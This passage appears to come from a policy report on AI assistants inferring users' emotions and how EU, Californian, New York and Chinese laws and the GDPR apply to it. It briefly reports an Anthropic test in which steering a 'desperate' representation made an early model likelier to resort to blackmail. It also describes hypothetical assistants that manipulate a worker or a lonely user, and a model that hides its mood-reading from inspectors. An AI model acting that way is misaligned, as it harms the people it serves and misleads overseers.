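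Sofroniew and colleagues also used dialogues in which the user and the assistant felt different emotions. They found that Claude has one set of emotion representations for whoever is speaking and a second, almost unrelated set for the other party. The same two sets appeared when the dialogue was between two unnamed people, so Claude does not seem to have representations reserved for the user's emotions.

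The researchers also did not find a lasting record of anyone's mood. The representations track whichever emotion matters for the current passage, and the model can look back at earlier passages when needed. The researchers trained a probe to detect a speaker's persistent emotional state, and it performed well above chance on test dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. An inspector who searched Claude's activations for a stored "user's mood" might therefore find nothing, even if Claude adapted to the user's mood in every answer.

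### What text alone reveals

Other researchers test how much a model can infer from what a person has written, without examining the model's activations. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine language models to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location, income and relationship status. One comment mentioned waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

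The models' first guess about a Reddit user's personal details was right in up to 85% of cases, and one of their first three guesses was right in up to 95%. They cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took about a 240th of the time. However, "right" means that a model agreed with the researchers, who had labelled the profiles by reading them, without asking the users. The researchers had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal such details, so the figures probably overstate how much models can infer from a typical message. But the models were at a disadvantage, because the labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the internet for the harder cases.

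Removing names and places from a text does not prevent these inferences. Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer many attributes after anonymisation software had cleaned the comments, because slang and context remained. *Beyond PII* (2025) likewise finds that this software does little against implicit clues, such as a landmark that identifies a city. In a simulation, Staab's team also showed that a seemingly harmless chatbot could steer a conversation so that users revealed private facts.

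Personality is closer to a state of mind than any of those eight attributes. Peters and Matz reported in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) that models could infer personality from social media posts. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) extended the claim to conversations with a chatbot. Personality is easier to infer than emotion because it changes slowly, so every message adds evidence. Estimates of it are also easier to check, because researchers can compare them with the person's own answers to a standard questionnaire. The weak results from transcripts of unscripted monologues showed how hard emotion is to infer from text.

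Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that extracts facts from a person's past ChatGPT conversations, draws conclusions from them and shows which messages each conclusion came from. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 conclusions about themselves, covering personality, relationships, goals and other topics. They considered 77% of them accurate.

That figure may be too high, since people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. In one case, the tool mistook details in a job advertisement that a participant had pasted into ChatGPT for facts about the participant. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request. An assistant with long-term memory could repeat such mistakes for months.

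### Detecting distress and age in ChatGPT

Some companies deliberately look for particular states of mind in their users. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that reason longer before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave three estimates of the share of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The third comes to the same number as the second.

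| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

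The groups overlap, so their numbers cannot be added together. OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, having outside mental health experts review them, and measuring how often such conversations occurred in real traffic. The estimates are based on signs in messages, not diagnoses. OpenAI called them an initial analysis that could change significantly as its methods and users changed, and they are now more than a year old.

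As with alerts about rare anger in calls, false alarms can outnumber real cases, and here they would also distort the estimates. If 0.15% of a million users showed signs of suicidal intent, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 real cases and almost 10,000 others. Counting the flags would put the share of users at 1.1%, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but does not explain how it corrected its estimates for them.

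OpenAI also reported that clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In conversations about emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer. These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from recognising distress better and how much from wording responses better once the model had recognised it. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which responses were desirable.

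OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards could fall short. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a test it had designed itself.

ChatGPT also has an age-prediction system meant to identify children automatically and apply stricter safeguards to them, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). Age is not a state of mind, but users may not have stated it or may have lied about it, so the system has to infer it. An error either leaves a child with the adult settings or restricts an adult.

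AI assistants can also adapt to users in less visible ways, without a dedicated system. In the Anthropic study, the "loving" vector rose just before Claude's reply in every test where the user's emotion differed from the one the reply called for, which suggests that the model was preparing a caring tone. Holmov and colleagues showed that changing a user's inferred income from middle to low shifted a model's travel suggestions towards cheaper options. Commercial uses are also growing. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced advertisements personalised to the content of conversations.

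### Responding, inferring, recording and passing on

An assistant can do four different things with a user's state of mind, though people often discuss them as one practice. Suppose a call-centre agent uses an assistant that her employer provides.

- *Responding*: She writes that she is furious about the new rota and wants help with a polite email. The assistant acknowledges her anger and drafts the email.
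- *Inferring*: She does not mention her feelings, but her messages are short, irritable and sent late at night. The assistant treats her as exhausted and keeps its answer brief.
- *Recording*: The assistant saves a note that she is unhappy at work and uses it in later conversations.
- *Passing on*: Her employer receives a report about her mood, or another company uses it to sell her something.

An assistant can do any of the first three without the fourth. The Italian start-up Myndoor inferred stress from employees' messages, but the Italian authority's warning was about the reports the company offered to employers.

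The users in Monteiro's study made similar distinctions. They rated their comfort with different uses of each inference on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.75 when the AI platform used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when other companies' software used it to act on the user's behalf. Even the nine participants with strong privacy concerns gave the platform's use an average of 3.56. One participant reasoned that she had chosen to give up some privacy for help with her emails, but that this choice did not extend to advertisers.

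The study did not ask about employers. Its participants were probably more relaxed than most people, because they all used ChatGPT regularly and had agreed to let a research tool analyse their histories. Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 4.82 for those they found neither intrusive nor surprising.

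Participants did not welcome every inference they considered accurate, and judged 23 of the 166 not useful for the system to know. One man who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about his family or emotions. This resembles what workers told the Michigan researchers about employers, but the participants here objected because an inference didn't belong in a particular setting, not because a superior had power over them.

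The four steps are sometimes hard to separate. Responding to a stated feeling takes some interpretation, since "I'm fine" can mean several things. Recording also involves more than keeping notes. If a company deletes the note about the agent's unhappiness but keeps her conversations, a model can draw the same conclusion again whenever someone asks.

### Whether an assistant can do without inference

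For many tasks, an assistant doesn't have to infer the user's state of mind to be useful, though developers could argue otherwise. It can translate a contract or find an error in a spreadsheet without any idea of how the user feels.

Other tasks depend on something the user has not said, usually a preference or a gap in knowledge. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests whether models can uncover unstated preferences through conversation and use them in their answers. They generally could, but their success varied considerably with the task. An assistant can often ask instead of inferring, as when a tutor asks which step was unclear rather than guessing from the student's tone. But constant questions would be tiresome, and a confused student may not know what to answer.

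The claim is strongest for people who are in danger but do not say so. In the painkiller example, an assistant that took the user at their word would respond cheerfully. It could still warn them about the dose, because that warning depends only on facts about the medicine. But to ask whether the overdose was deliberate, it has to consider a state of mind the user has not mentioned. An assistant barred from doing this would give a worse answer when the answer matters most.

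Experiments that remove part of an assistant's model of its user give some idea of what is lost by doing so. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, generated pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues to race, gender or age, such as slang or a reference to a festival. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. In five models, the cues significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups tested.

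The researchers then located the direction in the activations associated with each cue and removed it in three of the models. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

*h′ = h − α(v·h)v*

where *α* sets the strength. A value of 1 removes the component exactly, and higher values overshoot. On one model, at a strength of 5, this worked up to nine times as well as an instruction to ignore demographics. On another, the instruction sometimes pushed the recommendations further towards the cue.

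General ability changed little. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within 0.6 points of their original level at a strength of 1 and fell by at most 2.8 points at a strength of 5. But the answers to MMLU questions don't depend on who is asking, so losing a useful user model would hardly affect the scores. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that removing age cues could also remove suitable recommendations for children. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) observes that researchers have paid little attention to how much removing private information harms personalisation.

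The removal was also imprecise. The targeted kind of recommendation fell significantly in seven of the 18 combinations of model and cue, and the other cue's influence stayed the same in only three of those seven.

Emotions would probably be harder to remove than demographic cues, which are all that Yan and colleagues tested. Claude uses largely the same representations for the user's emotions while the user is speaking and for its own while it answers. These representations affect its conduct as well as its tone. In one of Anthropic's tests, strengthening the "desperate" representation made an early version of the model more likely to resort to blackmail, and strengthening the "calm" one made it less likely. A developer who suppressed these representations to stop Claude reading its users' emotions could also change how it behaves in unrelated situations.

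Exposing the user model instead of suppressing it leaves the assistant's abilities intact. In Monteiro's study, people who saw what a model could infer about them were more interested than distressed, and some wanted to correct its mistakes. But corrections can have side effects. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in a Llama model, answers about that attribute changed 78% of the time, but answers about the other attributes also changed 37% of the time. If a user corrected her age on a dashboard, the assistant might also change its estimate of her income.

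## Whether the ban's approach would work for AI assistants

The ban covers one kind of input (biometric data) in two settings (work and education), and exempts two purposes (medicine and safety). Those choices suit products that exist to read emotions, such as voice scoring in a call centre. An AI assistant, by contrast, detects people's moods while helping them with other tasks, such as drafting letters or explaining algebra.

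### Voice and text in the same conversation

Suppose an employee types to her employer's assistant that she can't face another week like this, and later says the same words aloud. On the Commission's interpretation, the ban does not apply to either conversation if the assistant infers despair only from her words, but it does apply if the assistant also uses the tremor in her voice. It is hard to trace whether a multimodal model used the tremor, so the people involved may not know whether the assistant is legal.

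One argument for treating text differently from voice or pulse is that people choose their words but have little control over the other two. Someone who says "I'm fine" has decided what to disclose, and software that infers otherwise from their voice overrides that choice. This is a good reason to worry more about a second of voice than a sentence of text, but it is weaker once an assistant has read months of an employee's messages. She chose to send each one, but she did not choose to reveal the patterns across them, such as later hours, shorter sentences and fewer jokes.

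For assistants, a distinction between what users state and what the assistant infers would make more sense, whatever the channel. The distinction blurs during a conversation, since even a plain statement needs some interpretation, but it is much clearer in stored notes. An auditor can check the note "said she is exhausted" against the conversation, whereas "seems depressed" is the assistant's own conclusion.

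### Work, school and home

Many people use one assistant for both work and personal matters, such as a spreadsheet in the afternoon and their divorce at night, sometimes on the same laptop. A rule that depended on the place or the hour would switch on and off during a single conversation. The Commission's example of a language app, which the ban covers only if a school requires students to use it, suggests a better test, based on who requires people to use the assistant and who can see what it infers about them. Under that test, an employer's assistant would count as a workplace tool even when an employee uses it at home, and her own account would count as private even in the office, unless her employer can read it.

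An assistant's memory makes it harder to keep home and school use separate. If a pupil tells an assistant about panic attacks one evening and uses the same account for a school project the next day, the saved note may affect what the assistant shows on the classroom screen. The ban restricts systems that infer emotions at school, but it has no clear rule for conclusions reached at home and used later at school.

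The ban is a poor fit for teaching. A spoken tutor that detects boredom in a pupil's voice and switches to a livelier example could violate the ban, while a tutor that infers the same boredom from typed answers would not. The concern about schools' power over pupils mostly applies to marks and reports. If the tutor keeps no record of the boredom, the school can't use it against the pupil.

When someone uses an AI assistant at home, no employer or school is involved, but the provider has power of its own. It holds the conversations, decides how the assistant behaves, and earns money from subscriptions or advertising. Users can usually leave a provider more easily than employees can leave a job, though someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort may find it hard. The provider's power is a reason to restrict what it does with a user's mood, but a much weaker reason to stop the assistant from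 noticing that the user is upset.

### Purposes that change after the inference

The ban's exemptions depend on why someone uses a system to read emotions. A fatigue alarm has one purpose, which the vendor can write down. An assistant that infers that a user is desperate, however, might show a helpline number, soften its tone, display an advertisement for a loan or add a line to a report. The purpose may become clear only months later, when someone reads the assistant's memory.

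The medical and safety exemptions would also be too narrow. A general assistant is not a CE-marked medical device, so the medical exemption wouldn't cover it. The safety exemption limits whom a system may monitor, but a provider that wants to find suicidal users has to scan everyone's conversations because it doesn't know in advance who is at risk.

The ban's exemptions do not cover ordinary help. If lawmakers extended the ban to homes with the same exemptions, a user could not ask a voice assistant to be patient when she sounds upset. To allow this, lawmakers would have to add an exemption for emotion recognition that users request for themselves, and limit it to that use so that the provider could not sell the results. The exemption would be risky at work because an employer could pressure its staff to make the request.

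### California's alternative

California's legislature made different choices in AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law forbids employers to use any AI-based "workplace surveillance tool" on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect data from the brain or nerves. As in the April draft, the term covers almost any tool that collects employees' data, including their communications and biometrics.

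The California law's definition plainly includes communications, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the law as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data. An employer that scores the frustration in its agents' chat messages would break the California law but not the EU ban, as the Commission interprets it.

| | EU ban | AB 1883 |
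|---|---|---|
| Input | Biometric data, on the Commission's interpretation | Any employee data a tool collects, including messages |
| People protected | Employees, contractors, applicants, pupils and students | Employees |
| Who can break it | Vendors and deployers | Employers |
| Exemptions | Medical or safety reasons | Possibly safety; some aviation and defence work |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 per violation |
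| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

The law does not define "emotional state", so courts will have to decide some of the questions that the Commission's Guidelines address in Europe. Teramind, for example, sells monitoring software that can alert employers to "toxic" tone or language in messages. If such software judges whether the writer is hostile, rather than just searching for insults, it probably infers an emotional state. HR Dive, a trade publication, mentions a milder case, Burger King's assistant Patty, which is built into employees' headsets and recognises phrases associated with friendliness. The company told the Associated Press that it meant to use Patty for coaching, not to track individuals. Patty would not infer feelings by counting how often someone says "welcome", but it might if it scored friendliness from tone of voice.

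The law probably doesn't cover job applicants, because it protects only employees, and someone in a video interview has not started work. The April draft also covered independent contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026). Business groups wanted them removed, and the final text mentions only employees. The law protects teachers, because school districts and public universities count as employers, but it does not protect pupils. A Californian school could therefore analyse pupils' faces for boredom without breaking AB 1883, as long as it did not analyse the teacher's face too.

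A general assistant can count as a surveillance tool if the employer provides it and it keeps employees' messages. But the law prohibits using such a tool for the purpose of inferring emotions. An employer that offers an assistant for drafting emails can argue that any inference about mood is a by-product. That argument fails once the employer asks the assistant which team members seem unhappy. A test based on purpose suits assistants better than one based on input, because it depends on what the employer wants to know and not on how the model works internally.

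The safety clause is poorly drafted. It permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the prohibition. An employer could argue that the condition after "if" applies only to tools used for purposes other than safety, so a safety tool may infer emotions. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) takes the narrower view that even safety tools must fall outside the prohibition.

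The bill's history doesn't settle the matter. The April draft allowed safety tools only if they made no inferences about emotions. A later version exempted any tool to the extent that it was used to ensure safety. Lawmakers then deleted that exemption, which supports the narrower view, but they did not restore the April draft's explicit condition. If the employers' view prevails, California's safety exemption will be wider than the EU's, because California's doesn't require the use to be strictly necessary.

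The defence exemption is clearer. It covers the development of aircraft for national airspace and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. But it applies only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, so an aircraft manufacturer could not rely on the exemption just to monitor staff morale.

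The $500 penalty looks trivial next to the EU's, but Barnes & Thornburg warn that it could add up, depending on whether courts count violations per employee, per use or per incident. For a call centre with 1,000 agents who each take 40 calls a day, the maximum would be $500,000 if courts counted each employee once, and $20 million for a single day if they counted every call.

The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law. According to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)*, amendments in the Senate removed employees' right to sue. The final text still lists employees among those who may recover the penalty but doesn't make clear how. The money can go to the employee, unlike an EU fine.

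The final law also drops the April draft's clause on legally protected activity. The unions behind the bill had pointed to Perceptyx, a survey company that claimed it could create a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to unionise. Under AB 1883, an employer may still use AI to predict this, as long as the AI doesn't infer anyone's emotional state. Other labour laws may restrict the practice. An employer might want to extract more than emotions from the messages an AI assistant reads.

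### Laws that require detection

Other laws require chatbot providers to notice certain states of mind. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Its definitions include software that recognises emotions in text, audio or video. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

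California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. It applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. According to GovBuddy's reprint of the law, *SB 243* (2025), from July 2027 operators must also report each year how often they made such referrals and how they detect suicidal thoughts. They must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, and may not include personal information in the report.

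Both laws are triggered by what the user expresses, so an operator could comply by responding to plain statements, without trying to work out who is hiding despair. But people often express suicidal thoughts indirectly, and a detector has to interpret the user's state of mind to catch more than a list of keywords would.

California went further on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm from a minor. The law, which OpenAI supported, also limits how long minors can use chatbots. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds that operators must assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could check how many real emergencies the detector misses and how many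 false alarms it raises.

SB 1119 requires an operator to respond to an inference about a user and also to share it with people who have power over that user. For most families, this sharing is the point of the law. But a teenager who is afraid of her parents may stop confiding in the chatbot once she knows it can alert them, and a false alarm could reveal something she never meant to tell them.

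China's rules apply to adults as well as children. The Interim Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out three graduated duties:

- If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
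- If a user's life is in danger or the user faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display reminders that the content comes from AI.

The draft had gone further, instructing providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), omits that general instruction. Article 13 now requires providers to identify safety risks promptly while protecting privacy, and to act when they discover that a user is in an extreme state. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) still describes this as a duty to detect emotional distress. A provider can hardly discover distress without looking for it, but it no longer has to rate every user's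 mood to find the few in danger.

The Measures also bar providers from making users emotionally dependent or manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Providers may not give conversation data to third parties unless the law allows it or the user explicitly agrees. The largest fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

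Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, compared China's draft with the New York and California laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). Xin argues that the American laws intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and otherwise let adults decide what relationship they want with AI, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself. An article on the website Just Security argues that the US should move in China's direction and regulate emotional dependence for all ages. Providers would then have to infer more, because dependence is a pattern over weeks that users don't state in a single message.

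These laws mostly avoid a conflict with workplace bans by excluding office software. SB 243 excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or business operations, New York excludes tools used solely for employee productivity, and China excludes work assistants that offer no continuing emotional interaction. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing uncertainty about whether SB 243 covers them.

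In California, the same assistant could be both a companion chatbot under SB 243 and a surveillance tool under AB 1883. Its operator would have to refer a suicidal employee to a crisis line, while her employer could not use the assistant to learn how she felt. Both can comply if the operator refers the employee without telling the employer. Compliance is harder for an employer that runs its own assistant, because it is also the operator and might have to rely on the unclear safety clause.

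### Rules about what happens next

Lawmakers can also allow the inference but restrict how people use it. The AI Act does this in two prohibitions that apply in every setting and carry the same maximum fine as the ban. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both prohibit a system only if it materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator does not have to prove that the company intended this.

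The harm threshold leaves out manipulation that does only minor harm. Suppose an AI companion infers that its user is lonely, and when he tries to end the conversation, it replies that it will miss him. He stays, and later renews his subscription. A European regulator would have to show that the reply was manipulative, that it changed his decision and that the harm was significant. A few months' fees probably would not qualify, though a growing dependence might. Article 5(1)(b) does not list loneliness in itself as a vulnerability. The case is simpler under China's Measures, which require a provider to stop when the user asks to leave and forbid it from prolonging the conversation to keep him there.

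The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill part of this gap. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on it covered addictive design and personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The Act could forbid the companion's reply without requiring proof of significant harm. But the EU has not yet adopted a text, and its consumer law generally protects people acting outside their trade or profession, so the Act would do little for someone using an assistant her employer provides.

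The GDPR applies earlier, when a company creates or stores the inference. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal sensitive facts such as health, sexual orientation or political opinions, unless an exception applies. In August 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this includes data that reveal such facts only indirectly. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it, so the Court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data.

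In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. An assistant's note that a user "seems depressed" is therefore likely to be health data even if the user is well. This helps with the accuracy problem, because people do not have to disprove an inference to be legally protected from it.

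But the protection depends on what the assistant infers. It covers depression, which concerns health, while boredom, resentment and ordinary anger are not on the list. AB 1883 comes closer to doing the reverse, since anger is clearly an emotional state and a diagnosis may not be.

The Court's broad approach also creates the difficulty that Solove describes, because almost any long conversation reveals something about a person's health. If all of this information counts as health data, a provider needs an exception for nearly every user. The obvious one is explicit consent, which providers can collect with a tick box at sign-up. The ruling would then lead to more consent forms without changing what assistants infer.

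### An office assistant that notices burnout

Suppose an employer gives its staff an assistant that reads their messages and listens to their meetings. The assistant also writes a weekly summary for managers, which the employer bought to learn how the team was doing. From one employee's late, curt messages and flat voice, the assistant infers that she is burned out. It softens its tone with her and saves a note. On Friday it adds a line to her manager's summary: "Shows signs of burnout; consider a lighter workload."

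| Rule | Inferring burnout | Softening its tone | Saving the note | Telling the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Prohibited from voice, not from text | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| AB 1883 | Probably prohibited, from voice or text | Probably allowed on its own | Suggests a prohibited purpose | Strongest evidence of a prohibited purpose |
| SB 243 and New York | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
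| China's Measures | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI Act's manipulation rules | No | Only if it causes harmful manipulation | No | No |
| GDPR | Needs an exception for health data | Same | Hard to justify | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Digital Fairness Act | Unlikely to help employees | Unlikely to help employees | Unlikely to help employees | Unlikely to help employees |

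The EU ban applies to an assistant that infers employees' emotions from their voices, but not from their written messages. The Commission refuses to exempt burnout monitoring, so an employer breaks the ban if the assistant uses an employee's tone of voice to assess her for burnout, even if no manager sees the result. The employer would not break the ban if the assistant drew the same conclusion from her written messages and included it in a summary for her manager. However, the assistant would probably be classed as high-risk from December 2027 if that summary influences how the manager evaluates her.

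Switching off the microphone would not help the employer in California. From January 2027 the employer would be using an AI tool on employees to assess their emotional state, and the summary would show that this was deliberate. It could reply that burnout is exhaustion rather than an emotional state, but this is a weak argument because burnout usually involves cynicism and detachment as well as tiredness. It could also reply that it wanted to protect her safety, but that depends on the unclear safety clause. If each weekly summary about her counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $26,000 a year.

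If the employer did not ask for a summary and the assistant only became gentler, AB 1883 would probably not apply, because nobody would be using the assistant for the purpose of inferring the employee's emotions. The EU ban might still apply if the assistant relied on her voice. California's law is more lenient on this point and has the better result, since the employee gets a kinder answer without her employer learning how she feels.

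The detection laws do little here, because the assistant is an office tool and the employee has expressed no thought of harming herself. China's Measures would not normally apply either, because they cover services offered to the public, and Latham & Watkins expect internal tools to fall outside them. If she used a companion app covered by the Measures, the provider would need her explicit consent or a legal basis to give the conversation to her employer.

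The AI Act's manipulation rules would matter only if the assistant used its conclusion against her. Suppose she is drafting a complaint about unpaid overtime, and the assistant infers that she is exhausted and warns her that a dispute would only drain her further. If that misleading advice led her to drop a valid claim worth several months' pay, a regulator could argue that it had distorted her decision and caused significant harm. Softening its tone to be considerate does not distort her decision or cause her significant harm.

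The GDPR gives her the broadest protection. A note about burnout very probably concerns her health, so the employer needs an exception under Article 9. Her consent would rarely count, because she depends on the employer for her job. The exception for occupational medicine requires someone bound by professional secrecy, such as a company doctor, and a line manager is not. The note might therefore be lawful in the doctor's file but not in the Friday summary. The Italian authority's warning to Myndoor supports this reading, although the company had offered employers only group results.

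It is less clear whether the GDPR covers the softened tone. A model that adapts one reply processes her data, even if it stores nothing. But if it never produces a label such as "burned out", it is hard to show that it inferred a fact about her health.

SB 947, a separate Californian law signed on the same day as AB 1883, restricts what the manager can do next. According to HR Dive, it forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss someone. But a manager who reads the summary, agrees with it and gives the next promotion to somebody else is not relying solely on AI, and has not dismissed anyone. Such a rule would do little for this employee, whereas one that kept the line out of the summary would protect her.

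### Whether to extend the ban on inference

A wider ban would forbid assistants to infer emotions from any input. It might apply only at work and school, or everywhere.

One advantage of the ban's approach is that an employee does not have to rely on her employer's restraint. If an assistant notes that she is burned out, the note can leak or turn up in a lawsuit, or a new manager who never promised to ignore it might use it. None of this can happen if the assistant never draws that conclusion.

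Workers also reveal more to assistants than to the products lawmakers had in mind. A call-centre tool analyses an agent's conversations with customers, while a worker may show an assistant her drafts, her private doubts about a project and the question she was too embarrassed to ask a colleague. If she needs the assistant for her job, she cannot avoid it, and she may start to watch her wording as call-centre agents already watch their tone. Such caution would also make the assistant less useful, because people get worse help when they hide what they don't understand.

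Extending the ban to text would remove the easiest way around it. California lawmakers have drafted such a rule in AB 1883, and the whole bill is only about 1,200 words long.

The main objection is that developers have no precise way to remove inferences about users' emotions from a model. To comply, a developer might instead train its model never to mention the user's mood. The model could still adapt to that mood, and users would lose the one visible sign that it was doing so. An inspector who read only the model's answers would conclude that the developer had obeyed the law.

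A ban would also seriously harm some users, especially those who hint at suicide without saying so. A provider could not follow a ban on all such inferences and also do what California and China expect. An exemption for emergencies would not solve this, because the assistant has to consider the user's state of mind before it can tell whether there is an emergency.

These objections are strong against a ban on what happens inside the model, but they have little force against a ban on producing an emotional assessment for someone with power over the user. An assistant can explain a spreadsheet patiently without giving a manager a mood score, and it can refer an employee to a crisis line without telling her employer. If the law defined "inference" as a label, score or note that an employer or school could obtain, the ban could cover text as well as voice without making assistants worse at their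 work. It should also cover requests in plain language, since a manager could get an assessment without a dashboard by asking "who seems unhappy this month?"

The case for banning emotion inference is weaker at home, because the user is often the only person who benefits from it. The main danger there is that the provider will put its own interests ahead of the user's. A rule against using someone's low mood to sell them things or keep them talking would address that danger directly and still let the assistant respond to the mood.

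Even the narrower ban at work would be hard to enforce in borderline cases. An assistant that is forbidden to report burnout could still tell a manager that an employee "might appreciate a check-in". That message names no emotion, and the assistant could have based it only on a missed deadline. But a manager who receives it every time an employee is miserable will soon learn to read it as a sign of misery.
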